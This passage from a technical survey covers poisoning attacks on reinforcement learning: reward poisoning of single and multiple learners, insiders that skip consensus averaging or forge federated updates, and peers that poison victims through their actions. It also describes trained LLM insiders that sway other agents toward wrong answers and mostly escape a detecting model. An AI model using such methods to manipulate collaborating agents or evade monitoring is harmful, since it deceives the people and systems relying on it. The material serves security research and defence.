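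In environments such as grids, with suitably short episodes, the time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states. The result requires a large Δ. It also requires few target states, because each additional target state can multiply a term in the time bound by the number of actions divided by the exploration rate, which is 20 with two actions and 10% random exploration.

In runs of 100,000 steps on the five-state chain, the agent departed from the target policy on about 9,430 steps under a non-adaptive attack with Δ = 0.2, and on about 30 under the adaptive attack with Δ = 1. These figures are not directly comparable, because the second attacker could make changes five times as large. But Zhang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of attack on chains of 3 to 12 states, with the same generous limit on the size of changes. The number of steps on which the agent departed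 from the target policy rose roughly exponentially with chain length under the best non-adaptive attack they found, and linearly under the adaptive attacks.

At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks no longer outperformed non-adaptive ones. Both still succeeded, even though 0.1 is below Δ₃, so the thresholds that guarantee success are higher than necessary. The fastest attacks relied on changes as large as the reward for reaching the goal, which a monitor might well notice.

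### Attackers who start with no knowledge

The adaptive attacker knows both the environment and the learner's table. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker that starts out knowing neither. It faces a series of learners in the same environment, such as robots that a company might install one after another in identical warehouses. It can watch their states, actions and rewards, and it assumes only that they learn efficiently.

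The attacker first uses some of the learners to explore the environment. It replaces each of their rewards with a 0 or 1 chosen by coin flip, regardless of what they do. This makes every action equally good, but a learner can only become confident of that by trying them all. As the learner tries them, the attacker records the true rewards and transitions.

Once its estimates are precise enough, the attacker calculates how much to lower the reward of each unwanted action so that the target policy is best in every environment that fits its records. It then applies these reductions to all the remaining learners.

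The number of scouts needed grows only logarithmically with the number of learners, so their share of the attack cost shrinks as the population grows. For the remaining learners, the attacker can bring its cost as close as it likes to that of a fully informed attacker by scouting more. The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state, which would not hold for a robot that can avoid an aisle indefinitely.

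The attacks described by Rangi and colleagues need only one learner. Their combined attack requires no knowledge of the environment, because the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. If rewards have no fixed range, the attacker can also succeed by changing rewards alone. For this, it estimates the average rewards but doesn't try to learn the transitions. When the learner chooses an action other than the target, the attacker reports a reward so low that the learner couldn't make up for it in the rest of the episode. These large changes add little to the total manipulation because the learner soon stops choosing other actions.

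Most of these theorems apply to environments with a limited number of states and actions. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to handle far larger environments, where the evidence is mainly experimental. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) tests attacks on several widely used algorithms, including PPO, on standard control tasks and in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The attacker does not know the algorithm or how the environment works, and it has too little memory and computing power to learn from the training history. It alters rewards according to a fixed false reward function, so the agent's usual learning process trains it for the wrong task.

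Xu and colleagues limited the number of steps the attacker could corrupt, the size of each change and the total change per episode. In most cases, corrupting a small fraction of training steps significantly lowered the agents' performance. This is a weaker result than installing a target policy, because any bad policy counted as a success. Their theoretical analysis also assumes that the agent reliably finds a near-optimal policy in any fixed environment, which nobody has proved for the deep learning algorithms they attacked.

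More recent work also studies attacks on targets other than rewards. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) targets an offline dataset's coverage, which is how well the recorded behaviour represents the behaviour a learner needs to evaluate.

### One outsider, many learners

An outsider with access to a shared log could attack the robots one at a time using the methods above, but *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can waste effort. In its example, two agents each choose between two actions. If the other agent takes action 1, an agent earns 3 from action 1 and 2 from action 2. If the other agent takes action 2, it earns 1 from action 1 and 0 from action 2. Action 1 is better by 1 in both cases, so an attacker who wants both agents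 to choose it does not have to change anything.

An attacker who ignored the other agent's choices could miss this. If action 1 mostly appeared in the log with its lower reward and action 2 with its higher one, action 2 would have the higher average reward. The attacker would then alter the log to fix this, although no change was needed.

Wu and colleagues instead change the rewards so that the target becomes a *dominant strategy* for every agent, meaning that each agent does better by following it no matter what the others do. The attack then works whichever algorithm the agents use and whatever they expect of one another, as long as none of them chooses an action that is worse in every case. Each agent needs to see only its own rewards to learn to follow the target. If the attacker minimises the total absolute change to the rewards, the problem is a linear programme, which standard software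 solves efficiently.

This generality can require the attacker to change a lot of data. If five robots each choose between two aisles, each robot's target choice has to beat the alternative under all 16 combinations of the others' choices, which makes 80 comparisons in every state. For ten robots, the number is 5,120. On some datasets, the attacker has to alter data for every comparison, and the minimum total change grows exponentially with the number of agents. On others, the target is already dominant and the attacker doesn't have to change anything.

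Many offline learners allow for uncertainty in their data, so Wu and colleagues require the target to be dominant in every game that is consistent with the poisoned log. If rewards lie between −b and b, an episode has H steps, and the agents' uncertainty about each average reward is at most ρ, the attack is feasible whenever the margin is no larger than

2b − (H + 1)ρ

With b = 1, H = 4 and ρ = 0.2, the attacker can obtain a margin of up to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the formula gives −0.5 and no longer guarantees that the attack is possible. More data reduces ρ, so a larger log can be easier to poison in this way. If some combination of actions never appears in the log, the attacker cannot force some learners to adopt the target at all.

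Liu and Lai call an attack on an agent that learns online successful if the number of departures from the target policy grows more slowly than the number of steps, and efficient if the attacker's cost also grows more slowly than the number of steps. They proved that in some environments, no attack that changes only rewards or only actions, based on the current state, can be both successful and efficient, even if the attacker knows the environment completely. Rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, so the attacker faces the same limit on punishment as in the two-state example.

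Having several learners adds another difficulty because their algorithms look for an equilibrium, and a game can have more than one. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. If all five robots would do well enough by keeping to aisle 7 together, they may end up there even if the attacker makes aisle 5 an equilibrium. The attacker also has to eliminate the other equilibria, including approximate ones that the algorithms might accept.

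A mixed attack that changes both rewards and actions overcomes these limits. Liu and Lai proved that it is successful and efficient against any agents whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, and that the attacker needs to know only which policy it wants them to learn. They also designed an approximate version for an attacker that must first discover that policy from its own reward function, and analysed its effect on V-learning, an algorithm that each agent can run separately. An insider normally cannot change the other agents' rewards or actions, so it has to influence them through its messages or its own behaviour.

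## How an insider corrupts what agents learn together

Figura and colleagues proved in 2021 that one insider's messages can be enough to control what every agent in a consensus network learns. The attacker sends its numbers to other agents as usual but doesn't average theirs into its own.

### The algorithm under attack

Figura and colleagues attacked a version of the consensus algorithm described earlier, which comes from *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018). Robot i's critic has parameters vⁱ, and its estimate of the team-average reward has parameters λⁱ. After each action, the robot moves that estimate, r̄, a little towards its own reward rⁱ and calculates two temporal-difference errors:

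δ = rⁱ + γV(s′) − V(s)

Δ = r̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

It updates its critic with δ and its policy with Δ, then sends λⁱ and vⁱ to its neighbours for the consensus step.

Each robot trains its critic on its own reward, but averaging the robots' estimates moves them towards the team's average reward, which is the goal. If three robots hold the same estimate and earn 0, 0 and 9, each moves its estimate towards its own reward, and the average of the three results is the same as if one robot had moved the estimate towards 3.

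This works only if averaging leaves the network's mean unchanged. The weights each robot uses must sum to 1, and so must the weights given to each robot's numbers across the network. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists both among the conditions for convergence, although the second needs to hold only on average. Five robots that all give one another and themselves a weight of 1/5 meet both conditions. If robot 1 skips the consensus step, it gives its own numbers a weight of 1, while the other four still give them 1/5 each. Its numbers then have a total weight of 1.8, and each honest robot's numbers have only 0.8.

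### Three estimates

Suppose three robots are estimating the team-average reward for a manoeuvre that pays robots 1 and 2 nothing and pays robot 3 a reward of 9. The correct answer is 3. Each robot starts from its own reward, and if all three average with equal weights, they reach 3 after one round and stay there. If robot 3 keeps sending 9 and never averages, the others move towards it:

| Round | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
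|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 6.33 | 6.33 | 9 |
| 4 | 7.22 | 7.22 | 9 |
| 10 | 8.84 | 8.84 | 9 |

Each round closes a third of the remaining gap. In a fully linked network of N robots with equal weights, each round closes 1/N of it, so a lone attacker in a fleet of 100 needs about 69 rounds to close half the gap. A larger fleet slows the attacker down but doesn't change the final result.

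The honest robots also learn from their own rewards between rounds, which pulls their estimates back towards 0. If each one first moves its estimate a fraction β of the way to its own reward and then averages, the estimates settle at 9/(1 + 2β). This is 4.5 for β = 0.5, 7.5 for β = 0.1 and about 8.8 for β = 0.01. The algorithm has to shrink β, its learning rate, towards zero, because otherwise randomness in the rewards would keep the estimates moving. The honest rewards therefore have less and less effect, while the attacker's weight in each average stays at a third, so the estimates converge to 9. Robots 1 and 2 then help robot 3 with a manoeuvre that earns them nothing, because they estimate that it gives the team an average reward of 9.

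### What the theorems prove

Figura and colleagues proved that the same thing happens to the robots' full critics and reward estimates. Their first theorem covers the case where the policies stay fixed. With probability 1, every robot's λ and v converge to the same values, which are the only solutions of

Fᵀ D₁ (Rʲ − Fλ) = 0

Φᵀ D₂ (Rʲ + γPΦv − Φv) = 0

The attacker is j, and Rʲ lists its average rewards, by state and action in the upper equation and by state in the lower one. F and Φ contain the features, fixed measurements such as positions and distances that the robots combine into their estimates. D₁ and D₂ weight each situation by how often it occurs, and P holds the transition probabilities. Both equations include only the attacker's rewards, not those of the honest robots. The upper equation makes λ the best linear fit to the attacker's reward, and the lower one makes v the value function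 that the attacker would learn if it trained alone.

Figura and colleagues begin the proof by showing that the parameters cannot grow without limit. They then show that the attacker's parameters converge, because the attacker ignores the other agents and so behaves like a single agent doing ordinary temporal-difference learning. Finally, they show that the disagreement between agents shrinks to zero. Since the attacker never adjusts to the others, the others must converge to the attacker's parameters.

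In the second theorem, the policies also change, but more slowly than the critics. Each honest robot judges its actions by Δ, which now measures whether the attacker is doing better than expected, so the robot adjusts its policy to raise the attacker's return. The whole network improves on the attacker's objective until it reaches a local maximum, as far as the critic and reward estimate can represent that objective.

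Both theorems assume exactly one attacker with a well-defined objective. Rewards must be bounded, the communication links must connect the whole network on average, and every policy must keep trying every action, so that the team can reach every state. All robots must use linear estimates built from the same features. Learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace, and the second theorem also requires the policy parameters to stay within a bounded region. Apart from the attacker, most of these conditions resemble those behind the original algorithm's guarantee. A designer who dismisses the attack because its assumptions are unrealistic must therefore also give up most of the case for the algorithm.

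Figura and colleagues point out that the attacker can train on false rewards instead of its real ones, so it can teach the network almost any objective it can express as a reward. Because every robot in this network sees the whole floor, robot 1 could give itself −1 whenever any robot enters aisle 7, and the others would learn to keep out. Checking whether the robots agree would not reveal the attack, because robots in a captured network agree as closely as those in an honest one.

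### Five agents on a grid

Figura and colleagues tested the attack in 2021 on five agents in a 6×6 grid, which gives about 60 million possible arrangements. Each agent had its own target square and could move in four directions or stay put. Its reward at each step was the negative sum of its distance to the target in squares and the number of agents it collided with. All five communicated with one another using weights of 1/5, and training lasted 200 episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

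Without an attacker, all five agents learned near-optimal policies and reached their targets. When agent 1 attacked by skipping the consensus step, it quickly learned a near-optimal policy, but the other four performed poorly. At the end of the illustrated run, only the attacker stood on its target square. The other agents affected the attacker's reward only through collisions, so agents learning to serve the attacker had reason to avoid colliding with it but no reason to look for their own targets.

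The agents in this test used neural networks, which the theorems do not cover, so the experiment suggests that the attack does not depend on linear estimates. Later in 2021, Figura, Lin and colleagues ran a longer test on a similar grid, with 10,000 episodes of 20 steps and results averaged over five runs. They compared three kinds of insider:

| Insider | What it sends | Effect on an undefended team |
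|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Estimates trained on its own reward, as in the original attack | The others maximise the attacker's return |
| Faulty | The same constant parameters at every step | The others perform poorly |
| Strategic | Estimates trained on the negative of the others' average reward | The others minimise their own returns |

The faulty agent corresponds to the fixed 9 in the example. The strategic agent needs the most knowledge because it must know the others' rewards. It also trains a separate critic on its own reward to guide its actions, because the critic it shares with the network is deliberately false. In these tests, the honest agents withstood all three insiders once they discarded extreme values before averaging. Researchers such as Lee and Panagou continue to develop resilient versions of the algorithm.

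### False numbers sent to a server

In federated learning, the server does the averaging, so an insider cannot skip it. In the basic version studied by Ma and colleagues, the server takes a plain average of the parameters θᵢ that the n agents return:

θ = (1/n) Σᵢ θᵢ

One agent that knows the other submissions can set this average to any value. With n agents, it can make the average equal u by sending n × u minus the sum of the other submissions. Suppose a parameter is now 1.0 and four honest robots return 1.2. To make the average 0.8, the fifth sends 5 × 0.8 − 4.8 = −0.8. Even if it cannot see the other submissions, it can roughly estimate them, because every honest robot starts from the model that the server last sent to everyone.

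An insider can also succeed without calculating anything, by returning the same parameters every round. If the honest robots change theirs only slightly in local training, the shared model follows the same path as before, from 3 to 5 to 6.33 and on towards 9.

When robots upload raw experience, an insider can invent it. Suppose four honest robots report 250 trips each and a fifth makes up 4,000. If the server gives every trip the same weight, 80% of its data is false, although only one robot in five is malicious. Unlike a federated server, this server can at least inspect the trips and limit how many it accepts from each robot.

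### Honest training on false rewards

A participant can also corrupt the shared policy without forging the parameters it sends, like the device with deceived sensors described earlier. Ma and colleagues call this local environment poisoning, and their main attack lowers the rewards from each local run:

r̂ = r − ε · ∇ᵣJ / ‖∇ᵣJ‖

Here r is the list of true rewards and r̂ the false one. J is the objective that the device's training tries to maximise, and ∇ᵣJ measures how strongly J depends on each reward. In this formula, ε is an attack budget that limits the total size of the change, rather than the share of data that an attacker may alter. The attacker lowers a reward more if J depends on it more strongly. If J is the discounted sum of three rewards with γ = 0.9, and the budget is 1, the attacker lowers them by 0.64, 0.57 and 0.52, whose squares add up to 1.

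When the agents use a critic, the attacker needs accurate values to decide which rewards to change, but it has to submit a critic that is wrong. Ma and colleagues therefore give the attacker two critics. The public critic starts each round from the server's model, trains on false rewards and goes back to the server. The private critic trains on the true rewards, never leaves the device and carries over from round to round. In their tests, attackers with two critics did more damage than attackers that used one critic for both purposes.

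Ma and colleagues also proved that a small enough falsification lowers the agents' average expected return in that round. The proof covers one attacker, one local training step per round and plain averaging. It also requires that the false rewards push the shared policy in a direction that hurts the whole group, which they establish only for a special case. This theorem is much weaker than those for the consensus attack because it guarantees only some loss in a single round, whereas the consensus theorems describe the final outcome for the whole network. A later version of the work, Ma, Etesami and Rathi's *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the damage grows with the square of the attack budget and that small systems and those with high learning rates are more vulnerable.

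In the 2023 experiments, one attacker with a budget of 1 could poison a system of three or four agents, depending on the task, when the agents used a basic policy-gradient method. The attack was more effective in systems of the same size that used PPO, where lowering the rewards by random amounts did little damage. When Ma and colleagues increased the system from 4 to 100 agents on Cart Pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a fixed proportion of attackers was always enough to poison the system.

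With a budget of 100, one attacker could poison a system of 100 agents. That budget is very large compared with the rewards in a typical run. A Cart Pole run of 300 steps, with a reward of 1 per step, has a reward vector with a Euclidean norm of √300, or about 17. Spreading a change of 100 evenly over that vector would turn every 1 into roughly −5. A server that takes a plain average does not limit how far one participant can move the result, so attackers can make up for being few by making larger changes.

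In their later paper, Ma and colleagues note that the poisoned participant may be a malicious insider or the victim of an outside attacker. The formula is the same in both cases, and the server receives the same parameters. An outsider can therefore do everything this kind of insider does if it can alter one robot's rewards and see enough of that robot's training to calculate J.

### Getting past a robust server

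Servers that simply average agents' updates are easy to attack. In *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Wang and Gong (2025) attacked servers that use robust aggregation. They assumed that malicious agents forge their updates or corrupt their own runs, and left out attackers who manipulate the environment or the rewards, which they consider often impractical. Ma and colleagues argue instead that false observations are the more likely attack because they require less access. Both can be right about different systems, since a robot's owner can usually rewrite its software, while a passer-by may be able to reach only its sensors.

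When a server takes the median of each parameter, an isolated extreme number has little effect, so attackers have to coordinate less conspicuous ones. In Fang and colleagues' notation, agents send proposed changes to the policy instead of full parameters. Earlier attacks tried to move the combined change as far as possible from its honest value, but distance can be a poor measure of harm. If the honest change is (1, 0), moving it to either (2, 0) or (0.5, 0.87) shifts it by about 1. The change (2, 0) still points in the right direction and may even speed up learning, whereas (0.5, 0.87) points 60 degrees away from it.

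Fang and colleagues' *Normalized attack* scales the server's combined updates with and without the attack to length 1, then maximises the distance between them, which depends only on the angle. The malicious agents start from the honest combined update and add a vector whose sign is opposite to the honest average in every coordinate. They scale this vector up and down, running the server's rule each time, until the angle stops growing. They then adjust the length of their updates in the same way. They need trial and error because the output of many robust rules does not change smoothly with the inputs, so the usual calculus-based methods do not work. Each round adds a small deviation, and over many rounds the policy drifts towards a poor solution.

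In the experiments, 30% of the 30 agents were malicious. One of the rules, FedPG-BR, was designed for federated reinforcement learning. It checks each update's direction and size against the median and also uses trial runs by the server.

| Task | Server's rule | What the attackers know | Reward without attack | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | FedPG-BR | The rule and everyone's updates | 500 | 101.4 |
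| Cart Pole | FedPG-BR | The rule and their own updates | 500 | 242.6 |
| Lunar Lander | Median | The rule and everyone's updates | 219.3 | −33.3 |

On Cart Pole, where the maximum reward is 500, FedPG-BR lost about four-fifths of that reward to attackers with full knowledge and about half to attackers who saw only their own updates. Fang and colleagues' own attack was the only one they tried that substantially damaged FedPG-BR on all three tasks.

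Attackers sometimes succeeded without such careful forgery. In one comparison, the malicious agents chose random actions in their own environments, which spoiled their training data. On Inverted Pendulum, another balancing task, a server using a trimmed mean reached a reward of 152.7, compared with 1,000 for plain averaging without an attack.

The Normalized attack requires attackers to know the server's rule. *When to Intervene?* describes a 2026 attack that works without this knowledge. Each compromised agent looks for states where the policy is almost undecided between actions, because a small push there is likely to change behaviour. The agent calculates an update that favours one fixed action in those states and adds it to its honest update. It then rescales the result to the length of the honest update and limits each parameter to a range based on its own past updates, so that the submission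 looks ordinary compared with them.

The choice of states made a large difference. In a test on Lunar Lander against FedPG-BR, attackers who intervened in the 5.7% of states where the policy was least decided lowered the final return by 148 points. Intervening in the same share of states at random lowered it by 92 points, and intervening in every state lowered it by only 37. Results varied in the wider tests, where 10 of the 30 agents were compromised. When the server used the median, the attack lowered the score by 434 points on Lunar Lander and 43 on Cart Pole. With plain averaging on Lunar Lander, the attacked policy scored 57 points higher than the clean one.

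## How an insider does harm through its actions

An insider that works on the same floor as its victims can harm them by getting in their way, without sending false parameters or training on false rewards like the insiders in the previous section. For example, when robot 5 blocks aisle 7, robot 3 learns to avoid it. Mohammadi and colleagues call this *implicit poisoning*, because the attacker changes the environment the victim learns from without editing the victim's rewards, transitions or data.

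### Poisoning through a peer

The attacker controls a peer that shares the victim's environment, and departs as little as possible from that peer's default policy. The victim then learns its best response to the peer's new behaviour. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's training process. If the victim learns offline, the peer only has to behave this way while the logs are being collected.

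Once the peer's policy π₁ is fixed, the victim faces an ordinary MDP with these rewards and transitions:

R(s, a₂) = Σ π₁(a₁ | s) R(s, a₁, a₂)

P(s′ | s, a₂) = Σ π₁(a₁ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the peer's action, a₂ is the victim's, and both sums run over the peer's actions. Each quantity is an average of what the peer's real actions would cause, weighted by how often the peer takes each one. The peer can only choose these weights, whereas an external poisoner can report any number.

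Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-step game. The peer picks a or b, and the victim picks a, picks b or does nothing. The victim gets a reward of 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch, and r, a value between 0 and 1, for doing nothing. By default the peer always picks a, so the victim learns to pick a. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing instead, and wants that choice to be better than the others by a margin η.

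Suppose the peer picks a with probability p. The victim then expects p from picking a, 1 − p from picking b and r from doing nothing, so the attack works if

r ≥ max(p, 1 − p) + η

The larger of p and 1 − p is never below 0.5, so r has to be at least 0.5 + η. The peer also has to randomise, because a victim can match a predictable peer every time and earn 1. With a margin of 0.05, the two attackers compare as follows:

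| Attacker | r = 0.6 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Peer | Succeeds if p is between 0.45 and 0.55 | Fails for every p |
| Outsider who alters rewards | Reports 1.05 for doing nothing, a change of 0.45 | Reports 1.05 for doing nothing, a change of 0.65 |

When r is 0.4, even a peer that tosses a fair coin makes guessing the victim's better option, with a reward of 0.5. The outsider succeeds in both cases, as long as rewards have no fixed upper limit.

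When the peer can succeed, it may have to behave conspicuously. For r = 0.6, the workable policy closest to the default is p = 0.55, so a peer that used to pick a every time now picks b 45% of the time. Mohammadi and colleagues measure the size of this change by adding the absolute changes in the two probabilities, which gives 0.9. They also proved a minimum change for any successful attack, which grows with the victim's initial preference for other actions and shrinks as the possible rewards get larger. For this game the minimum is only 0.2, so the change an attack actually needs can be far larger than the minimum.

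In one of the simulations used to test the attack, the victim managed a warehouse's stock and the attacker controlled customer demand, which was random by default. The target policy was to top the stock up to seven items. Forcing the victim to adopt this policy became harder when the victim was less exact about choosing the best policy, because the target then had to outperform the alternatives by a larger margin. It also became harder when the peer followed the attacker's policy only part of the time.

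In another simulation, the victim received more reward the closer it stayed to a goal but lost reward for being near the attacker's agent. The attacker wanted the victim to stop about three units short of the goal. Against the best-trained attackers, victims kept almost exactly the same average distance from the goal as the target policy would have.

### Deciding whether an attack is possible

An outsider who can change rewards without limit knows in advance that some attack will work, but a peer may be unable to determine whether any of its attacks will. In an environment with many states, the peer's behaviour in one state affects both the rewards there and how often the victim reaches other states. The conditions for a successful attack therefore involve products of rewards and visit frequencies, both of which depend on the peer's policy, so the problem lacks the linear form that makes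 reward poisoning easy to solve.

Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether any peer policy can force a given target is NP-hard. No efficient method can settle every case unless P = NP, in which case many other problems that seem to have no efficient method would have one too. The proof uses one of these problems, 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. An example of a clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

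The proof turns each puzzle into an environment. Chance picks a clause, and the peer picks one of the three ways to satisfy it. What happens next depends on that choice:

- If the peer picks "x is true", the victim can take a sure payment or go on to a room where the peer's behaviour sets the reward. The target policy is to go on, which is best only if the room pays more than 1.
- If the peer picks "x is false", the victim can stop with nothing or go on to the same room. The target policy is to stop, which is best only if the room pays less than 0.

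The peer has a single policy for the room, so the room cannot yield a reward both above 1 and below 0. A successful peer therefore never picks "x is true" for one clause and "x is false" for another, and its choices form a solution to the puzzle. Conversely, any solution to the puzzle gives the peer a successful policy. An outsider would avoid this difficulty by reporting a high reward for the room to victims who should enter it and a high reward for stopping to those who should not.

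This hardness gives a particular warehouse little protection, because it concerns the worst possible cases. If the peer affects the victim's rewards but not where the victim goes, and the victim visits every state whatever the peer does, the problem becomes convex and a standard solver finds the optimal attack. Mohammadi and colleagues used this fact to build a search method for harder cases. Each round treats how often the victim visits each state as fixed, solves the easier problem, changes the peer's policy slightly and recalculates the visits. On a navigation task with nine states, each round took about 0.04 seconds on a laptop, and they ran 200 rounds. The method can miss an attack that exists, but this limitation does not protect the victim when the method finds one.

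### Opponents and team-mates after training

A victim that has stopped learning is easier to attack in one respect, because its policy is a fixed part of the attacker's environment. The attacker therefore faces a single-agent problem and can use standard reinforcement learning to find the behaviour that hurts the victim most.

Gleave and others tried this on simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). The robots played two-player contests such as a penalty shootout between humanoids, in which the kicker wins by getting the ball between the posts. The victims had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents. As Mohammadi and colleagues describe the result, an opponent trained specifically against these victims could still make them play significantly worse using only its own movements. Others later extended the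 idea to games that are not zero-sum, and to victims with a hidden backdoor that an opponent's actions can trigger.

In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Liu, McCalmon and colleagues attacked teams whose agents had trained together but acted separately, each on what it could observe. The attacker takes over one agent, for example by hijacking its network connection, while the others keep the policies they were deployed with. Because those policies were trained with competent team-mates, a hostile team-mate can create situations that the other agents rarely or never met in training, where their neural networks may respond badly.

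Liu and colleagues tried four ways of choosing the compromised agent's actions. The simplest overrides the agent's normal action at random moments. The second overrides it only when the agent's normal policy strongly prefers one action, on the theory that the choice matters then. The attackers in *When to Intervene?* do the opposite because they want to change what a policy learns rather than disrupt what it does. The third trains the agent to take the actions that most change its team-mates' next moves, and the fourth trains it to minimise the team's total reward.

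An attacker that doesn't know the other agents' policies can still use these methods. It watches the team, infers what reward the agents seem to be pursuing, trains imitations of them and practises against the imitations.

Across three environments, including the video game StarCraft II, the attacks reduced the team's reward by 33% to 89.6%. Some of that loss may come from the insider not doing its own job rather than from misleading the others, and the figures do not separate the two. In one environment, three agents have to cover three landmarks, so an agent that wanders off leaves a landmark uncovered even if its team-mates carry on perfectly.

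The weakness persists in algorithms newer than those tested in 2022. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, cite studies from 2020 to 2026 in which a single compromised teammate severely degraded the then-leading cooperative policies. They cite work on coordinated attacks too, such as the 2025 Wolfpack attack, whose designers also studied training against it.

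### One insider among language models

Language-model agents working as a group influence one another mostly through messages. Usually no consensus step forces an agent to average its neighbours' values into its own, so an insider has to persuade the other agents. This harms the group's decision without changing the other agents' parameters.

*Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simple game. Three honest agents running on GPT-4o started at random positions on a line from 0 to 20 and had ten rounds to gather at one of them. Each round, every agent sent a short message and chose its next position. Prompts made each honest agent stubborn, suggestible or neutral.

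When all four agents were honest, the group agreed in 95% of games. The rate fell to 86% when one was replaced by an insider prompted to prevent agreement, and to 83% when the insider was trained by reinforcement learning. The three-point gap could easily be chance, since each rate comes from 500 games. The results also varied with the mix of personalities. Two stubborn agents and a neutral one agreed more often when the trained insider took part, in 96% of games instead of 82%.

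Six months later, *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger effects. Its insider uses logged conversations, which any member of the group would have, to train a *world model*, here a small language model that imitates the honest agents' replies. The insider then practises against this model using reinforcement learning. In debates, it also drafts several messages each round and sends the one that the world model predicts will sway the others most.

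From the second round of a debate onwards, the imitation gave the same answer as the real agent 82.7% of the time. A second sample from the real agent's own model did so 84.7% of the time, so the imitation had little room to improve.

Ju and colleagues used the same gathering game and a debate, each with three honest agents and one insider. In the debate, the agents discussed multiple-choice exam questions for three rounds, and the insider argued for a particular wrong answer. The insider ran on a smaller model than the honest agents did.

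| Task | No attack | Strongest attack used for comparison | Trained insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games that end in agreement | 46% | 24%, from always moving to the far end of the line | 14% |
| Honest agents' final answers that are correct | 69% | 43%, from an earlier trained persuader | 25% |

The comparison for the gathering game leaves out a simplified version of Ju and colleagues' own attack, which reduced agreement to 23%. Their honest agents played the game poorly even before the attack, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-4o.

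The insider learned to present derivations that seemed to lead to the wrong answer, assert that answer confidently and claim that the group had already agreed on it. Another language model that read the debates identified the insider in 13% of them, compared with 59% when the attacker was the earlier persuader. It also flagged a participant in 20.5% of debates with no attack.

The attack was ineffective in the gathering game when the honest agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, one of six models tested, and when the insider could talk to only one other agent. The insider did the most damage when all the other agents could hear it.

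### A team-mate that ignores the plan

These experiments measure what particular insiders achieved against particular teams, whereas Sun and Wang study what a team can guarantee against any insider of a given kind. In their *Byzantine team MDP*, a central planner chooses an action for every agent at each step. An unknown group of compromised agents, which stays the same throughout, sees the whole plan and may replace the actions assigned to its members before the agents act. The planner observes the state, its own plan, the reward and the next state. It never learns which agents are compromised, what they did instead or what joint action the team carried out.

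The *security value* W(π) of a policy π is the expected return it earns against the most harmful replacements. The best achievable security value, v\*, is what the team can guarantee if it plans well. A planner who knew the environment and the identity of the compromised agents could calculate it by working backwards from the last step:

Vₕ(s) = maxₐ minᵤ E[r + Vₕ₊₁(s′)]

Here h is the step, a is the plan and u is what the compromised agents do instead. The value after the last step is 0, and v\* is the value of the initial state at step 1. Each u can depend on a, because the attackers see the plan first.

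If they have to choose without seeing it, the calculation changes. The planner picks a probability p(a) for each plan, and the attackers respond to the probabilities:

Vₕ(s) = maxₚ minᵤ Σₐ p(a) E[r + Vₕ₊₁(s′)]

An example from Sun and Wang also applies to the warehouse. Robots 3 and 4 each enter aisle 5 or aisle 7, and the team's reward is 1 if they choose different aisles and 0 otherwise. A planner chooses robot 3's aisle, and robot 4 is compromised. If robot 4 sees the planner's choice, it enters the same aisle and the team gets 0. If it doesn't, the planner can choose robot 3's aisle at random, and the team gets ½ on average. Robot 4 may still know the planner's policy, so the team would get 0 if the planner were predictable.

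Randomising can thus be essential against an attacker that cannot see the plan. Sun and Wang proved that it is never necessary against one that can, because some policy that fixes one plan for each state and step does as well as any other. Such an attacker sees the result of any random choice before it moves, so randomising does not hide the plan from it. For a real team, this means that keeping orders secret from other members until they act can help, and that randomising routes helps little if every robot receives the full schedule.

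### Why good results cannot certify security

A planner normally has to learn its policy from experience. Sun and Wang measure its progress by *security regret*, the total over K episodes of v\* − W(πₖ), where πₖ is the policy it uses in episode k. This charges each policy for what a hostile team-mate could have done to it, whether or not that happened. Ordinary regret in this setting uses mₖ, the expected return against what the compromised agents actually did. The two are related by an exact identity:

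Σ (v\* − W(πₖ)) = Σ (v\* − mₖ) + Σ (mₖ − W(πₖ))

The last sum is the *response gap*. It is never negative, and it grows when the attackers do less harm than they could.

The planner cannot observe that gap, and Sun and Wang proved that this makes it impossible to certify security from results alone. Their proof uses two environments, which could be two warehouses. In both, robot 3 takes aisle 5 or aisle 7 once per episode, and the planner even knows that robot 4 is compromised. Robot 4 can block only aisle 7 in the first warehouse and only aisle 5 in the second. The reward for a trip is 0 if robot 4 blocks it and 1 otherwise.

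Now suppose that robot 4 never blocks anything. Every trip then earns a reward of 1 in both warehouses, whichever aisle the planner chooses, so the planner's ordinary regret is zero. Its records are also identical in both, so it cannot tell which warehouse it is in. The secure choice is aisle 5 in the first warehouse and aisle 7 in the second. If the planner picks aisle 5 with probability q, its security value is q in the first and 1 − q in the second. Since v\* is 1 in both, the two shortfalls add up to 1 in each episode and to 100 over 100 episodes. The expected security regret is therefore at least 50 in one of the warehouses.

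No amount of data helps, because the missing information is about something robot 4 could do but hasn't done. A year of perfect deliveries shows how robot 4 has behaved so far, but it is evidence about the team's security only if there is some reason to think that a hostile robot would have revealed itself.

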